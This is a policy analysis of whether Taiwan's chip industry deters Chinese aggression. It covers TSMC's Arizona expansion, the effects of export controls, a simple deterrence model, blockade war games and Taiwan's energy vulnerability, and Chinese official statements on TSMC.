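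The usual objection to chip sales is that they would strengthen a military rival. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that the Biden administration imposed the controls to deny China the computing power for frontier AI, and that the Chinese army is working AI into autonomous systems, operational planning and battlefield simulations. Thompson concedes that his plan would "unleash China in terms of AI", but he argues that DeepSeek's success had already cast doubt on whether the controls could prevent that.

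That answer is incomplete, because controls can be worth having even if they only slow China down. In the inequality, chip sales raise *L*, but they can also raise *p*, China's chance of success, by improving its military AI. If renewed dependence raised the chance of success China needs to justify an attack by three points, and better AI raised its actual chance by the same amount, Taiwan would be no safer. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect.

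Chips are also durable. A country that loses its oil imports runs short within months, but the AI accelerators it already has keep working for years. A Chinese company that owned a warehouse full of Nvidia chips would keep them in a war and lose only future deliveries. If it rented the same chips in Malaysia, the operator could cut off its access on the first day of the war. For deterrence alone, renting computing power to China is therefore better than selling it chips, but rental is the option that Washington has just restricted. Rental also has a drawback, because a customer can train a model abroad and take it home.

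### TSMC's factories in Arizona

American dependence is falling much more slowly than the announcements suggest. TSMC picked Phoenix for an advanced fab in 2020 and has since raised its planned investment from $12 billion to $265 billion. At a groundbreaking on December 4, 2026, Trump put the total at $365 billion. The company said he had in effect double-counted $100 billion it had announced in July, but the White House stood by the higher figure, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The plans now include 12 fabs and packaging plants and a research center.

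Only one of these plants is making chips.

| Plant | Process | Status in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Building complete, crews installing machines | Second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and the newer A16 | Machines due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | – | Early construction | No date found in TSMC's latest announcements |
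| Fifth fab | – | Ground broken on December 4 | No date announced |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | No date in the December announcement |

Most of these details come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the date for the third fab's machines. TSMC had started early work on the fourth fab and the packaging plant by April, on a schedule that runs past 2030 (Phoenix Business Journal, *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*, 2026).

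Yields at TSMC's first Arizona fab match those in Taiwan, and Apple expects the fab to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026. A phone contains several chips, though, and Apple has not said what share of its supply these will be. In July 2025 Bessent said that the Arizona site met 7 percent of American chip demand (TrendForce's *TSMC's Arizona Fab Reportedly Meets Only 7% of U.S. Chip Demand* (2025)).

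Packaging remains the largest gap for AI chips, and making more wafers in Arizona will not close it until TSMC or another company can package them in volume outside Taiwan.

TSMC also brings each new process to Arizona later than to Taiwan. It began volume production at 3 nm in Taiwan at the end of 2022, nearly five years before it plans to do so in Phoenix. Construction accounts for part of the delay, but Mickle reports that Taiwan's government has an unofficial rule that TSMC must introduce its newest technology on the island first. Thompson sees some truth in Trump's complaint that Taiwan uses TSMC as leverage to secure American protection. TSMC's main research teams are also in Taiwan. If a war cut the Arizona fabs off from them, the fabs might keep making the chips they already made, but they would struggle to move to the next process.

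Meanwhile, TSMC is building faster at home than abroad. 张's *台积电法说会*, which covers the company's October 2026 earnings call, reports plans for 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six overseas, so roughly 30 percent of the new plants would be outside Taiwan. City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* similarly gives Arizona about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below once the announced fabs are complete. Most of the rest would be in Taiwan.

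The new American fabs will do little to reduce reliance on Taiwan for older chips. Mickle reports that Taiwan makes a third of the basic chips in cars, tractors, pacemakers and similar products. Companies have no commercial reason to build fabs for these chips in the United States while TSMC's old ones are so cheap to run. Thompson worries that China's heavy investment in these older processes gives it another reason to want TSMC out of action, since China would then be one of the few large suppliers left. Losing basic chips could stop car factories and would give Beijing leverage, though it would not slow American AI much.

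### The January 2026 deal and the 40 percent goal

Chips made in the United States cost over 25 percent more than chips from Taiwan, so customers avoided them, and manufacturers would not build fabs without customers. The Biden administration tried to break this deadlock with subsidies, while Trump has relied on tariffs. In early 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, to choose between running Intel's factories and building more of his own in America. Wei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that Nvidia would buy more chips from Arizona so that TSMC could expand there, according to Mickle.

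The pressure led to a trade agreement in January 2026. According to the Stimson Center, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit to help them. In return, Taiwan got lower tariffs, and chip companies that build in the United States can avoid some chip duties. Mickle puts the new investment at $150 billion, perhaps because TSMC had pledged the other $100 billion the year before.

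Washington wants more than that. Lutnick has told chip executives that their companies should buy half their chips from American plants or pay a 100 percent tariff. According to Mickle, he also aims to move 40 percent of Taiwan's chip manufacturing to the United States. The Stimson Center instead describes the goal as having American plants meet 40 percent of domestic demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term in January 2029.

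Taipei replied in February 2026 that moving 40 percent of its chip capacity was "impossible". It is right about the timing, at least, under either definition. If US plants met about 7 percent of demand in 2025, they would need almost six times the output to reach 40 percent, and more than eleven times if demand doubled. TSMC expects to have two Arizona fabs in volume production by then, and perhaps a third starting. Samsung and Intel will add to this, but the industry association SEMI expects the United States to have only about 10 percent of world chip production in 2030, about the same share as in 2020.

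Taiwanese companies are expanding abroad anyway. In September 2026 Lutnick said that tariffs were coming for companies that did not make chips in the United States. AsiaOne quoted Tien Wu, an executive at the packaging company ASE, as saying of expansion abroad, "I don't think we have a choice." The Stimson Center warns that Washington's forceful approach has made people in Taiwan trust the United States less.

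### High and low dependence

The table combines the two countries' dependence in an example with invented numbers. It gives *L*<sub>chips</sub> and *D* as percentages of *V* and *K* together. As in the earlier example, raising the chance of American intervention by ten points lowers China's chance of success by four points.

| China's dependence | US dependence | *L*<sub>chips</sub> | *D* | Added chance of US intervention | Protection from chips |
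|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Large (10) | Large (4) | Larger (10 points) | 10 points |
| High | Low | Large (10) | Small (1) | Smaller (2 points) | 9.8 points |
| Low | High | Small (4) | Large (4) | Larger (10 points) | 4 points |
| Low | Low | Small (4) | Small (1) | Smaller (2 points) | 3.8 points |

The last column is the rise in the chance of success that China needs plus the fall in the chance it has. In the first row, for example, that is 10 − 4 + 4.

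China's dependence matters more than America's. When it drops, Taiwan loses six points of protection, whether or not TSMC's Arizona factories reduce American dependence too. When only American dependence drops, Taiwan loses almost nothing, because the smaller *D* makes up for the weaker American motive to fight. That balance depends on the numbers chosen. Onshoring would make Taiwan safer if chips hardly affect an American decision to fight, but less safe if China is unlikely to go to war over AI.

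The world is moving toward a situation in which China needs Taiwan's chips less but the United States still needs them badly. If a war then cut off the supply, China would gain as much from the American shortage as it lost from its own. The chips would protect Taiwan only by making the United States more likely to intervene.

Thompson would prefer the second row, in which China is dependent and the United States is not. So would McKinney and the investor Mark Rosenblatt. In RealClearPolicy's *Revive Taiwan's 'Silicon Shield'* (2022), they argued that TSMC should move research as well as fabs abroad. If China then invaded, it would lose its supply of leading-edge chips while its rivals kept theirs, which McKinney and Rosenblatt call the worst possible outcome for Beijing. That prospect would be a strong deterrent if China stayed dependent, but Washington only partly controls whether it does.

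### Is a window closing for China?

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that China may be tempted to attack before new American fabs make a cut-off less damaging. McKinney and Rosenblatt conceded in 2022 that moving production abroad might "quite possibly" tempt Beijing in the short term. They still wanted to start at once because they expected the military balance to keep shifting toward China.

The window is closing only if an attack is worthwhile for China now and worth more now than later. A fall in *D* makes a later attack less attractive, but other changes could easily outweigh it. Suppose both kinds of dependence are high today and low in ten years. In the example, China would then gain three points less from cutting off American chips but lose six points less from its own shortage. Its chance of success would also be 3.2 points higher because the United States would be less likely to intervene.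 Waiting would leave China 6.2 points better off, even if its army did not improve.

The window appears if onshoring sharply reduces *D* and little else changes. Suppose China's own dependence stays the same, and chips don't make American intervention more likely, now or later. Then a later attack would be worth three points less, and Beijing would have some reason to hurry. But each point its military added to its chance of success would cancel one of the three. A decade of shipbuilding and training could plausibly add more than three points, although new American and Taiwanese missiles could offset that gain.

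China would have a much stronger reason to hurry if its leaders expected American AI to change the military balance. If they believed that their chance of success would drop from 60 to 40 percent once American forces had better AI, waiting would lower their chance by 20 percentage points, far more than the three at stake in Arizona. This version of the argument is more serious, and it depends more on what China's leaders believe about AI than on when TSMC opens its fabs.

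The dates don't fit a rush in 2027 either. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point to several events close together: Xi's order that the army be ready to invade by 2027, a Communist Party congress late that year, and elections in Taiwan and the United States in 2028. But they doubt that the United States will gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. If they are right, China could wait until the end of the decade and give up very little of *D*. American dependence may even grow until then, as AI companies buy more chips and TSMC adds most of its new capacity in Taiwan. Any pressure to act before the window closed would be strongest around 2030, when a third Arizona fab and the first packaging plants might be running.

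TSMC could change that schedule. It has already moved the start of production at its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027, 张 reports, and it is looking at sites in Texas. Opening packaging plants sooner would reduce *D* more than opening another fab whose wafers still had to cross the Pacific for packaging. It would also shorten the period in which Beijing could foresee the end of American dependence and still gain from a cut-off.

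Beijing has good reasons to wait. SMIC is still improving, Chinese toolmakers have only begun to replace foreign machines, and the army has yet to recover from its corruption scandals. Each year of peace should reduce the harm a chip shortage would do to China. Waiting would become less attractive if Chinese chipmaking stalled under tighter tool controls while TSMC's Arizona plants expanded on schedule and American AI pulled ahead. China would then face its own chip shortage, a shrinking chance to cause one in the United States, and a stronger opponent every year.

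## Blockade, and how ready Taiwan is for it

China could put heavy pressure on Taiwan without landing troops. If Chinese ships controlled shipping around the island, Beijing could decide each day which cargo got through. It could let chips out while holding back fuel, tighten the controls if Taipei resisted, and relax them if other governments grew alarmed. The fabs would stay intact, and Washington would have to choose between accepting the controls and firing the first shot.

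A blockade that cut off Taiwan's fuel but let its chips out would weaken both halves of the shield argument, because China would avoid a chip shortage and the United States would have less reason to fight. But it would be hard for China to cut off the fuel while keeping Taiwan's fabs running.

### Quarantine and blockade

A blockade stops traffic to Taiwan by military force. In a quarantine, coast guard or customs officers control the traffic through inspections. A blockade is an act of war under international law and a quarantine is not, as Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, explained in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), a presentation of blockade war games. Because Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, it could describe even heavily armed inspections as domestic law enforcement, perhaps under a rule about making or exporting chips.

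Hsu (2026) argues in *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray-Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* that a quarantine or blockade is more likely than an invasion in the near future. Hsu, a political scientist at National Taiwan University, wrote the paper as a visiting scholar at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. He notes that China's big exercises since 2022 have practiced surrounding the island and closing its ports more than landing on it. Taiwan is also better prepared for a landing than for a blockade. And Xi's purges have left many senior military posts vacant or in the hands of newcomers, who would struggle to run something as complicated as an invasion.

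The exercises are the weakest part of this evidence. The Institute for the Study of War, quoted in the Taipei Times, found that the December 2025 drills simulated blocking the routes to Kaohsiung, Keelung and Hualien. But an invasion might also begin by closing the ports, and China may rehearse a blockade in public mainly as a threat. The purges are better evidence, though new commanders will gain experience. Hsu also expects a quarantine to turn into a blockade quickly, so Beijing might not be able to keep the quarantine mild.

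He also worries about undersea internet cables. Between 2019 and 2023, each of Taiwan's cables suffered damage about once every two years, compared with once every five years worldwide. Taiwan has no repair ship of its own. If China cut the cables during a quarantine, the government would have trouble telling its citizens or the world what was happening.

### From inspections to blackouts

Shipping companies would react first. In *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), all the experts the CSIS team interviewed expected commercial lines to obey Chinese notices to mariners. Almost all shipping contracts have a clause that ends insurance in the affected area if permanent members of the UN Security Council fight each other. When 1 percent of ships are lost in a conflict, insurers charge 3 to 4 percent of a ship's value, and in practice commercial cover breaks down before losses reach 10 percent. China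 might therefore stop most trade by seizing only a few ships.

Taiwan imports about 97 percent of its energy. Natural gas, which generates half of the island's electricity, would run out first. Taiwan stores it as a very cold liquid that slowly boils away, so large reserves are expensive. The table compares figures from Hsu, CSIS and Taiwan's Energy Administration. The Energy Administration's figures are as of February 2026 and come from *封鎖啟示錄*, a special report by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN.

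| Fuel | Share of electricity | Stock, per SETN | Stock, per Hsu | Stock in the CSIS games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 50.6% | 11 days | 11 days | About 10 days |
| Coal | 31.2% | – | About 1 month | 7 weeks |
| Oil | Under 2% | 5 months | 3 months | 20 weeks |

The estimates agree on gas, which matters most. Taiwan's three main gas terminals and the coal port at Taichung are all on the west coast, within range of Chinese missiles, according to a report quoted by Fox News.

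Without gas, Taiwan would lose about half its electricity in less than two weeks. Without coal, it would lose another 31 percent, leaving about 18 percent. CSIS put the remainder at 20 percent, which it considers enough only for emergency services. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop at that level.

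The fabs would become a political problem well before then. TSMC used 28.77 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, a tenth of the island's electricity according to *TSMC's Power Demand Hits 10% of Taiwan's Supply* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026). TSMC's total includes its fabs abroad, so the 9 percent in *TSMC Consumes 9% Of Taiwan's Electricity* (Saleem, 2026) is probably closer. Taipower, the state power company, forecasts that Taiwan's whole chip industry will use 17.7 percent in 2026 (香港中通社, *台當局估2030年半導體產業用電佔比近25%*, 2026).

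Once the gas ran out, TSMC at full output would need nearly a fifth of the remaining electricity, and the chip industry as a whole more than a third. The government could cut off the fabs, losing export income and the goodwill of foreign customers, or it could keep them running while homes and hospitals went short. A planned shutdown would at least avoid much of the damage that a sudden power cut does to wafers and machines.

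Saleem reports that a proposed law would make TSMC generate its own power. This would help little in a blockade if the company's generators burned imported gas. Renewable energy made up 11.4 percent of the electricity its Taiwanese fabs used in 2025, according to TSMC's *A Practitioner of Green Power*, but wind and solar output varies, and a fab needs constant power.

As chip deliveries stopped, foreign customers would press both governments for a settlement. Cancian and his co-authors worry that other countries would urge Taiwan to submit in the hope that a quick deal would restart trade. Beijing would face complaints too. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) argues that Chinese leaders still care about their reputation, especially in poorer countries. Hundreds of thousands of Southeast Asians live and work in Taiwan, so their governments would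 have a direct stake. Still, more of the pressure would probably fall on Taipei, because Taiwan is the weaker party and few companies or governments would want to risk their business with China as well.

### The CSIS blockade games

CSIS ran 26 war games set in 2028, using "blockade" for everything from coast guard inspections to open war. The organizers fixed in advance how far each side would go in 21 of the games, and the players decided in the other five. In the 21 games, the levels set for China ranged from boarding ships, to using submarines and mines, to openly attacking ships, to fighting a wider war. Taiwan could stay in its own waters or attack Chinese forces farther out, and American forces joined the fighting in some games.

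Each turn represented a week. The designers calculated how many merchant ships were available, how many reached Taiwan, and how their cargo affected the island's electricity and economy. They assumed that half of Taiwan's sailors and a tenth of the foreign crews on Taiwanese ships would agree to run the blockade. Taiwan started with just two gas tankers under its own flag.

| China's action | Response | Result |
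|---|---|---|
| Coast guard and militia board ships | Taiwan's military fights back | Taiwan can defeat the effort |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan fights with American munitions but no American forces | China destroys 40 percent of inbound ships |
| Open attacks on ships at sea | American and Taiwanese forces escort convoys | In one game, electricity falls to 35 percent but recovers fully within 20 weeks, at a cost of over 100 merchant ships and dozens of warships |
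| Wider war, with attacks on the power grid | The United States strikes the Chinese mainland | Taiwan struggles to keep its power on even if fuel arrives |

Without American forces, Taiwan thus has its best chance against the mildest form of blockade, but it would have to shoot at forces that Beijing calls police. If China used its navy, Taiwan had to give in or get direct American help. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, who took part in CSIS's panel discussion, doubted that Washington could easily build a coalition. She said a Chinese conquest of Taiwan would clearly threaten neighboring countries, but having to send ships on a longer route would not.

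In two of the five free games, the fighting grew into a general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Japan and Guam. In others, the players found a way to stop the fighting. Cancian and his co-authors conclude that China could not blockade Taiwan safely or without serious losses.

The games assume that Taiwan resists, which leaves a large gap in their conclusion. In a quarantine, Beijing would mainly hope that Taiwan does not resist. The Institute for the Study of War's *From Coercion to Capitulation* describes how China might push Taiwan into a political settlement without an invasion or even a full blockade.

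Let *g* be the chance that Taiwan gives way, *B* the value to China of the concessions, *L*<sub>q</sub> the economic cost of the quarantine, *e* the chance that it becomes a war, and *H* the net harm of that war to China. A quarantine then pays if

***g* × *B* > *L*<sub>q</sub> + *e* × *H***

Suppose that, as shares of *V*, the full political value of unification, *B* is 30 percent, *L*<sub>q</sub> is 4 percent and *H* is 50 percent, and that Taiwan has a 40 percent chance of giving way. A quarantine would then be worthwhile only if the risk of war were below 16 percent. Two wars in five games is a rate of 40 percent, far above that limit, though five games are much too few to estimate the real risk. China could also lower the risk by backing down early and calling the operation an exercise, whereas it could not call off an invasion without an obvious defeat.

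Letting chips through would reduce *L*<sub>q</sub> and probably *e*, since fewer countries would suffer. The world's dependence on Taiwan's chips does little to deter this kind of operation and gives China something to bargain with.

### A forced sale of TSMC

Collins and Erickson's scenario for Rice University's Baker Institute shows how Beijing might bargain. In it, China uses military exercises to force the sale of 51 percent of TSMC. The exercises begin on May 1, 2027, with live fire around Taiwan. Ships must stop for inspection off Fujian, the Chinese province across the strait, and aircraft must land there first. Xi personally assures the heads of the main suppliers and customers of Taiwan's chipmakers that their shipments are safe and that coal and gas will reach the power plants supporting the fabs. Elsewhere on the island, food and fuel run low and unemployment climbs. The White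 House keeps its forces out of the exercise zones.

By August, TSMC's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. The heads of SMIC and a Chinese state chip fund then call TSMC's chairman with an offer. If he and Taiwan's government refuse, the exercises may go on for months.

At that price the stake would cost $153 billion, less than a tenth of what the first year of a war might cost China. The energy side of the plan is less convincing. Taiwan has one main power grid, so fuel for the fabs' electricity would also power Taipei, unless Taiwan's government rationed power in the fabs' favor. China could therefore hardly keep TSMC running for long while putting heavy pressure on the island.

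Beijing might also not want to use so much leverage on a company. If its leaders care far more about unification than about the fabs, they would probably ask for political concessions first. But people in Taiwan might find a demand for shares easier to accept than a demand for sovereignty.

Collins and Erickson suggest giving Taiwan's government a "golden share" in TSMC, like the one Britain has in the engine maker Rolls-Royce, which would let it veto a takeover. A veto would stop a quiet purchase, but in a blockade Beijing would be pressing the government as hard as the company. Their proposal that American authorities cancel any coerced sale looks stronger. In 2023, American investors held 41 percent of the TSMC shares traded in Taiwan and 68 percent of its New York–traded securities, and Chinese ships can't pressure an American court. TSMC could also give its employees shares that become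 void if China takes control, so they would lose money by cooperating.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

In 2026 Taiwan lost its gas deliveries from Qatar when the Strait of Hormuz closed. *The maritime chokepoints that could be worse than Hormuz* (Labh, 2026) describes how Iran closed the strait by attacking ships and laying mines, after which the United States blockaded Iranian shipping. In June, Taiwan's state energy company, CPC, expected deliveries to resume in early September if the strait reopened (Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*).

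Taiwan coped fairly well with the crisis, but it was expensive. Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* that the government brought forward its winter fuel planning after the conflict spread to the Red Sea in July, but domestic supply was stable and consumers noticed little. Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget* describes a package of NT$607.6 billion ($19.8 billion), nearly 70 percent of it for energy subsidies and investment.

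Losing Qatar's gas, and the helium that fabs also need, does not seem to have hurt TSMC much. Its share of the foundry market reached a record in the second quarter, while the Strait of Hormuz was closed.

Other governments treated the closure as a warning. Asian countries began to rewrite their energy strategies, according to Silver (2026), in *The Strait of Hormuz crisis threatened Asia's oil and gas lifeline*. Chatham House reports that private discussions in Europe about planning for a Taiwan crisis intensified. Trump said in July that the United States would take over the strait and charge a 20 percent toll on cargo in return for providing security, according to 鄒 (2026), in *能源安全不能再靠僥倖？*. Taiwan might likewise have to pay for American escorts.

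A Chinese planner would be encouraged that a navy much weaker than China's kept most commercial shipping away for months, even with the United States in the war. The same fact supports the CSIS assumption that trade would stop early in a blockade.

The comparison fails in other ways. Taiwan could buy gas from other countries because its own ports were open, whereas in a blockade no seller could deliver. Foreign companies could not replace Taiwan's chips as easily as Taiwan replaced Qatar's gas. Chatham House points out that manufacturers that switch chips must change their software and have their products recertified. The United States was also already fighting Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, so we can infer little from the case about whether it would fight to open a route that China had closed.

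### Does faith in the shield leave Taiwan unprepared?

Critics fear that people in Taiwan neglect their defenses because they trust chips to protect them. ISDP writes that recent polls show widespread belief in the shield, and it urges Taiwan to strengthen its military rather than rely on chips. But it gives no percentages, sample sizes or question wording, so its claim is hard to evaluate. The wording matters because people who think chips guarantee an American rescue have less reason to want more missiles than people who think chips only make war somewhat less likely.

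Taiwan does not seem very complacent. Hsu reports that defense spending reached 3.32 percent of GDP in 2026, the highest share since 2009, and that the government has lengthened conscription from four months to a year. In August 2025 the government also proposed a special budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about $40 billion) through 2033 for drones, missiles and munitions, but by February 2026 the opposition-controlled legislature had repeatedly blocked it. The former White House official David Feith said in Taipei that Taiwan's defense spending is too low for the danger, which is a fair criticism. But spending rose as the world came to depend on Taiwan for AI chips, and the delay in passing the special budget seems to result more from a fight between parties than from faith in TSMC.

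Taiwan's bigger weakness, if Hsu is right about what China will do, is that it has prepared for the wrong kind of attack. Mobile missiles and drones can sink landing ships, but they can't escort a gas tanker through a blockade. That takes warships and aircraft, and Kavanagh thinks Taiwan could never buy enough to match China. Fuel reserves and sturdier power plants would be a better investment. CSIS calculated that if no ships got through, a well-prepared Taiwan would still have 80 percent of its electricity by the eighth week, while one that had moved further from coal and nuclear power toward gas would have 20 percent.

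Taiwan shut its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. In March 2026, President Lai Ching-te announced that the government planned to restart two nuclear plants, provided they were safe, the government could manage the waste, and the public agreed. In a Formosa poll taken just afterward, which Hsu cites without giving the sample size, 63.2 percent of respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks and 18.7 percent saw more drawbacks. Supporters of Lai's party were more divided, at 47.8 to 30.1 percent. The two plants' four reactors could generate roughly 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about as much as TSMC uses. A reactor can run for more than a year on one load of fuel.

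The nuclear shutdown probably left Taiwan more exposed to a blockade than any shortfall in its defense budget did, and it had little to do with chips. Hsu traces it to the ruling party's long opposition to nuclear power, which grew out of the struggle against authoritarian rule. The government also plans to add nearly 26 gigawatts of thermal capacity by 2035, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan raises power demand forecast on AI, chip industry growth*. These plants will need imported fuel.

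Defenders of Taiwan's strategy see chips as a way to pay for defense and win friends. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes a bet that technology, from advanced chips to drone swarms, can deter Beijing. Taiwan's economy grew 8.76 percent in 2025, so a defense budget held at the same share of GDP would have grown as fast. Fan reports that Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told the forum where Feith spoke that Taiwan's chip industry was doing better than ever. TSMC is building a €10 billion fab in Dresden with three European companies, and Chatham House wants European governments to share more intelligence with Taipei.

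The argument about money is sound, but the one about friends is weaker, because Chatham House itself says only the United States can deter China militarily. Taiwan would have to spend the money on gas tanks, reactors and tankers before a crisis, since it could not build them in the eleven days its gas would last. The chip industry that earns this money is also making the energy problem worse. Taipower expects chipmakers' electricity use to more than double by 2035, to 110 billion kilowatt-hours, according to TechNews' *台電估今年半導體用電量 520 億度，2035 年增至 1,100 億度* (2026). That would be about 30 percent of Taiwan's electricity use.

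## What Chinese officials and analysts say about chips, AI and Taiwan

Deterrence depends on what Chinese leaders expect to lose and gain, not on outside economists' estimates. In public, Xi and the Communist Party base their claim to Taiwan on sovereignty and national history. Most mentions of TSMC come from spokespeople, economists and commentators, who disagree about what it is worth to China.

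### Who is speaking

Xi heads the Party's leading group on Taiwan, a small body that coordinates policy toward the island. The Taiwan Affairs Office shares its staff with the Party office that serves this group, as Kung Hsiang-sheng of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research explained in 2021. The Taiwan Affairs Office is therefore close to the people who decide policy. But its official duties include propaganda aimed at Taiwan, so its spokespeople may use their regular press conferences to say what they want people there to believe.

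| Source | Closeness to decisions | Position on chips and Taiwan | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and the Party's main documents | Highest | The claim to Taiwan rests on sovereignty and national revival | Public reasons may not be the private ones |
| Commerce Ministry | High on technology, low on war | Regulates chip designs that go abroad, without linking them to Taiwan's status | The latest rules are a draft |
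| Taiwan Affairs Office | High | Unification is not about TSMC, and Washington is exploiting the company | Propaganda is part of its job |
| Chen Wenling, economist | Moderate: worked at a think tank under the state planning agency | China must seize TSMC if the West imposes Russia-style sanctions | She was giving advice, not announcing policy |
| Hupan Kanju and Chen Feng, commentators | Low, as far as anyone outside can tell | TSMC would help China, or prosper with it, after unification | They may be writing to persuade |

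Censorship makes it safer for a Chinese writer to call for seizing TSMC than to argue that the army would fail or that Taiwan is not worth a recession. Public writing therefore probably understates how much officials worry about *L*, the economic loss. An article that censors leave online also doesn't necessarily reflect official policy.

### The reasons Xi and the Party give

In November 2021 the Chinese Communist Party adopted its third resolution on its history. The resolution called settling the Taiwan question "a historic mission and an unshakable commitment". Pacific Forum's *Taiwan gains ground internationally but will China retaliate* (2022) points out that the passage came near the end, where such documents usually discuss Taiwan, and that the Party did not announce a faster timetable.

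The Chinese government's most recent white paper on Taiwan, *The Taiwan Question and China's Reunification in the New Era* (Taiwan Affairs Office and State Council Information Office, 2022), opens with a chapter calling Taiwan's place in China "an indisputable fact". A week after it appeared, Liu Jieyi, then director of the Taiwan Affairs Office, said that unification and national rejuvenation had entered "an irreversible historical process", in a translation published by CSIS. Xi's warning to Trump in May 2026 was also about Taiwan's status. Brookings (2026) concludes that for the Party the Taiwan question has always been "primarily about sovereignty and regime legitimacy".

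All this fits the view that *V*, the political value of unification, matters most. But Xi would have good reasons to keep quiet about the fabs even if he wanted them. Talking about them would encourage TSMC's engineers to leave and its customers to move production abroad, and it would make unification look like a way to seize the fabs rather than a national cause.

The best public clue to how Xi weighs what China would lose in a war is a private conversation he had with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that he had told her Washington was trying to goad China into attacking Taiwan, and that a conflict with the United States would destroy many of China's achievements. He may have wanted to reassure a European visitor, though he had reportedly given Chinese officials a similar warning. If he meant it, he does consider the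 harm a war would do, but the harm he mentioned would come from fighting the United States, not from losing chips.

Some analysts look at how Xi has weighed the economy against other political goals. In a 2022 column for Taiwan News, Courtney Donovan Smith listed policies that Xi had pursued despite the economic damage, including his crackdown on technology companies and the "zero-Covid" lockdowns. He concluded that nobody outside knows how much Xi would sacrifice. China abandoned zero-Covid in December 2022, after protests and a sharp slowdown. Xi will therefore accept heavy losses for a political goal, and although he has reversed course at least once as losses and discontent grew, he could not call off a war over Taiwan so easily.

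### The Taiwan Affairs Office on TSMC

The Office's website published a reply to McKinney and Harris on December 23, 2021, about a month after their article. Data Center Dynamics' *Taiwan should adopt a broken nest policy and destroy TSMC* quotes its main point, that China's pursuit of unification is "definitely not for TSMC." According to McKinney, the reply filled a whole page and quoted the China Times, a Taiwanese newspaper whose owner has large business interests in China. An article on an official website carries less weight than a statement by the Office's director or by Xi.

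The denial is weak evidence about the capture motive, because Beijing had reason to issue it whether or not it was true. Even if the fabs mean a great deal to China, denying it makes a threat to destroy them look pointless. The denial also doesn't rebut McKinney's point that chips can change what China would lose and gain from an invasion, whatever the motive for it. That point is true, but it shows only that chips could matter, not that Chinese leaders give them much weight.

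The website wrote in the headline of its reply that American scholars were encouraging Taiwan's government to destroy TSMC to prevent unification by force. This summary of the plan is fairly accurate. It included both that Taiwan would carry out the destruction and that it would be responding to an attack, facts that the later disinformation campaign tended to omit.

The Office has since focused on Washington. In January 2025, after Taiwanese media revived Colby's remarks about destroying the fabs, its spokesperson Chen Binhua said that some Americans saw TSMC as meat on a chopping block and would destroy it if they couldn't have it, according to Global Times' *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'* (2025). He called this a warning to people in Taiwan about relying on the United States. The Party-owned newspaper wrote that Colby wanted the fabs destroyed if "a conflict" broke out,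 but didn't say who would start it.

Spokespeople make much the same point about TSMC's factories in Arizona. Global Times' *Mainland spokesperson warns of harm to Taiwan's industries* (2024) reports that Zhu Fenglian accused Taiwan's ruling party of using the company as a "pledge of allegiance" to Washington. Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office* translates the Office's December 2025 warning that joining an American-led chip supply chain would ruin the island's "economic lifeline". A month later, after President Lai praised TSMC's American investments, the Office accused his government of being willing to destroy the roots of Taiwan's industry (Taiwan Security Monitor).

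The Office thus insists that TSMC has nothing to do with unification but objects every time the company moves closer to the United States. Beijing might object because it wants to capture the fabs or keep American companies vulnerable. It could also want neither and be using the objections as propaganda, because many people in Taiwan fear losing their best industry.

The same message appears when Taiwan restricts sales to China. In June 2026 Taipei was considering a ban on AI chip sales to all customers in China, as part of its trade talks with Washington. A Chinese expert quoted in Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) warned that Taiwan would become a "hollowed-out island". He talked about the harm to Taiwan, though the ban would also deprive Chinese buyers of chips. Chinese officials seldom advertise their own dependence, so we can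 infer little about the size of *L* from their silence.

### Chen Wenling's call to seize TSMC

The clearest Chinese argument for capturing TSMC comes from Chen Wenling, then chief economist of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a think tank that the state planning agency oversees. Speaking at Renmin University in Beijing in May 2022, she said that "we must recover Taiwan" if the West imposed "destructive sanctions" on China like those on Russia. She added that "we must seize TSMC" to rebuild China's supply chains, according to Taipei Times' *Chinese action on TSMC advocated by economist*. Guancha, a nationalist news site, posted the transcript a week later.

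Western accounts often leave out that she was describing a response to sanctions. The Taipei Times found it hard to see how this would happen, since the West had imposed its harshest sanctions on Russia only after the invasion of Ukraine. But her order of events matters for deterrence. If sanctions had already cut China off from Western markets and technology, it would have less left to lose from a war (a smaller *L*), and the fabs would look more useful. This is close to Copeland's argument that a country may fight when it expects to lose its trade anyway.

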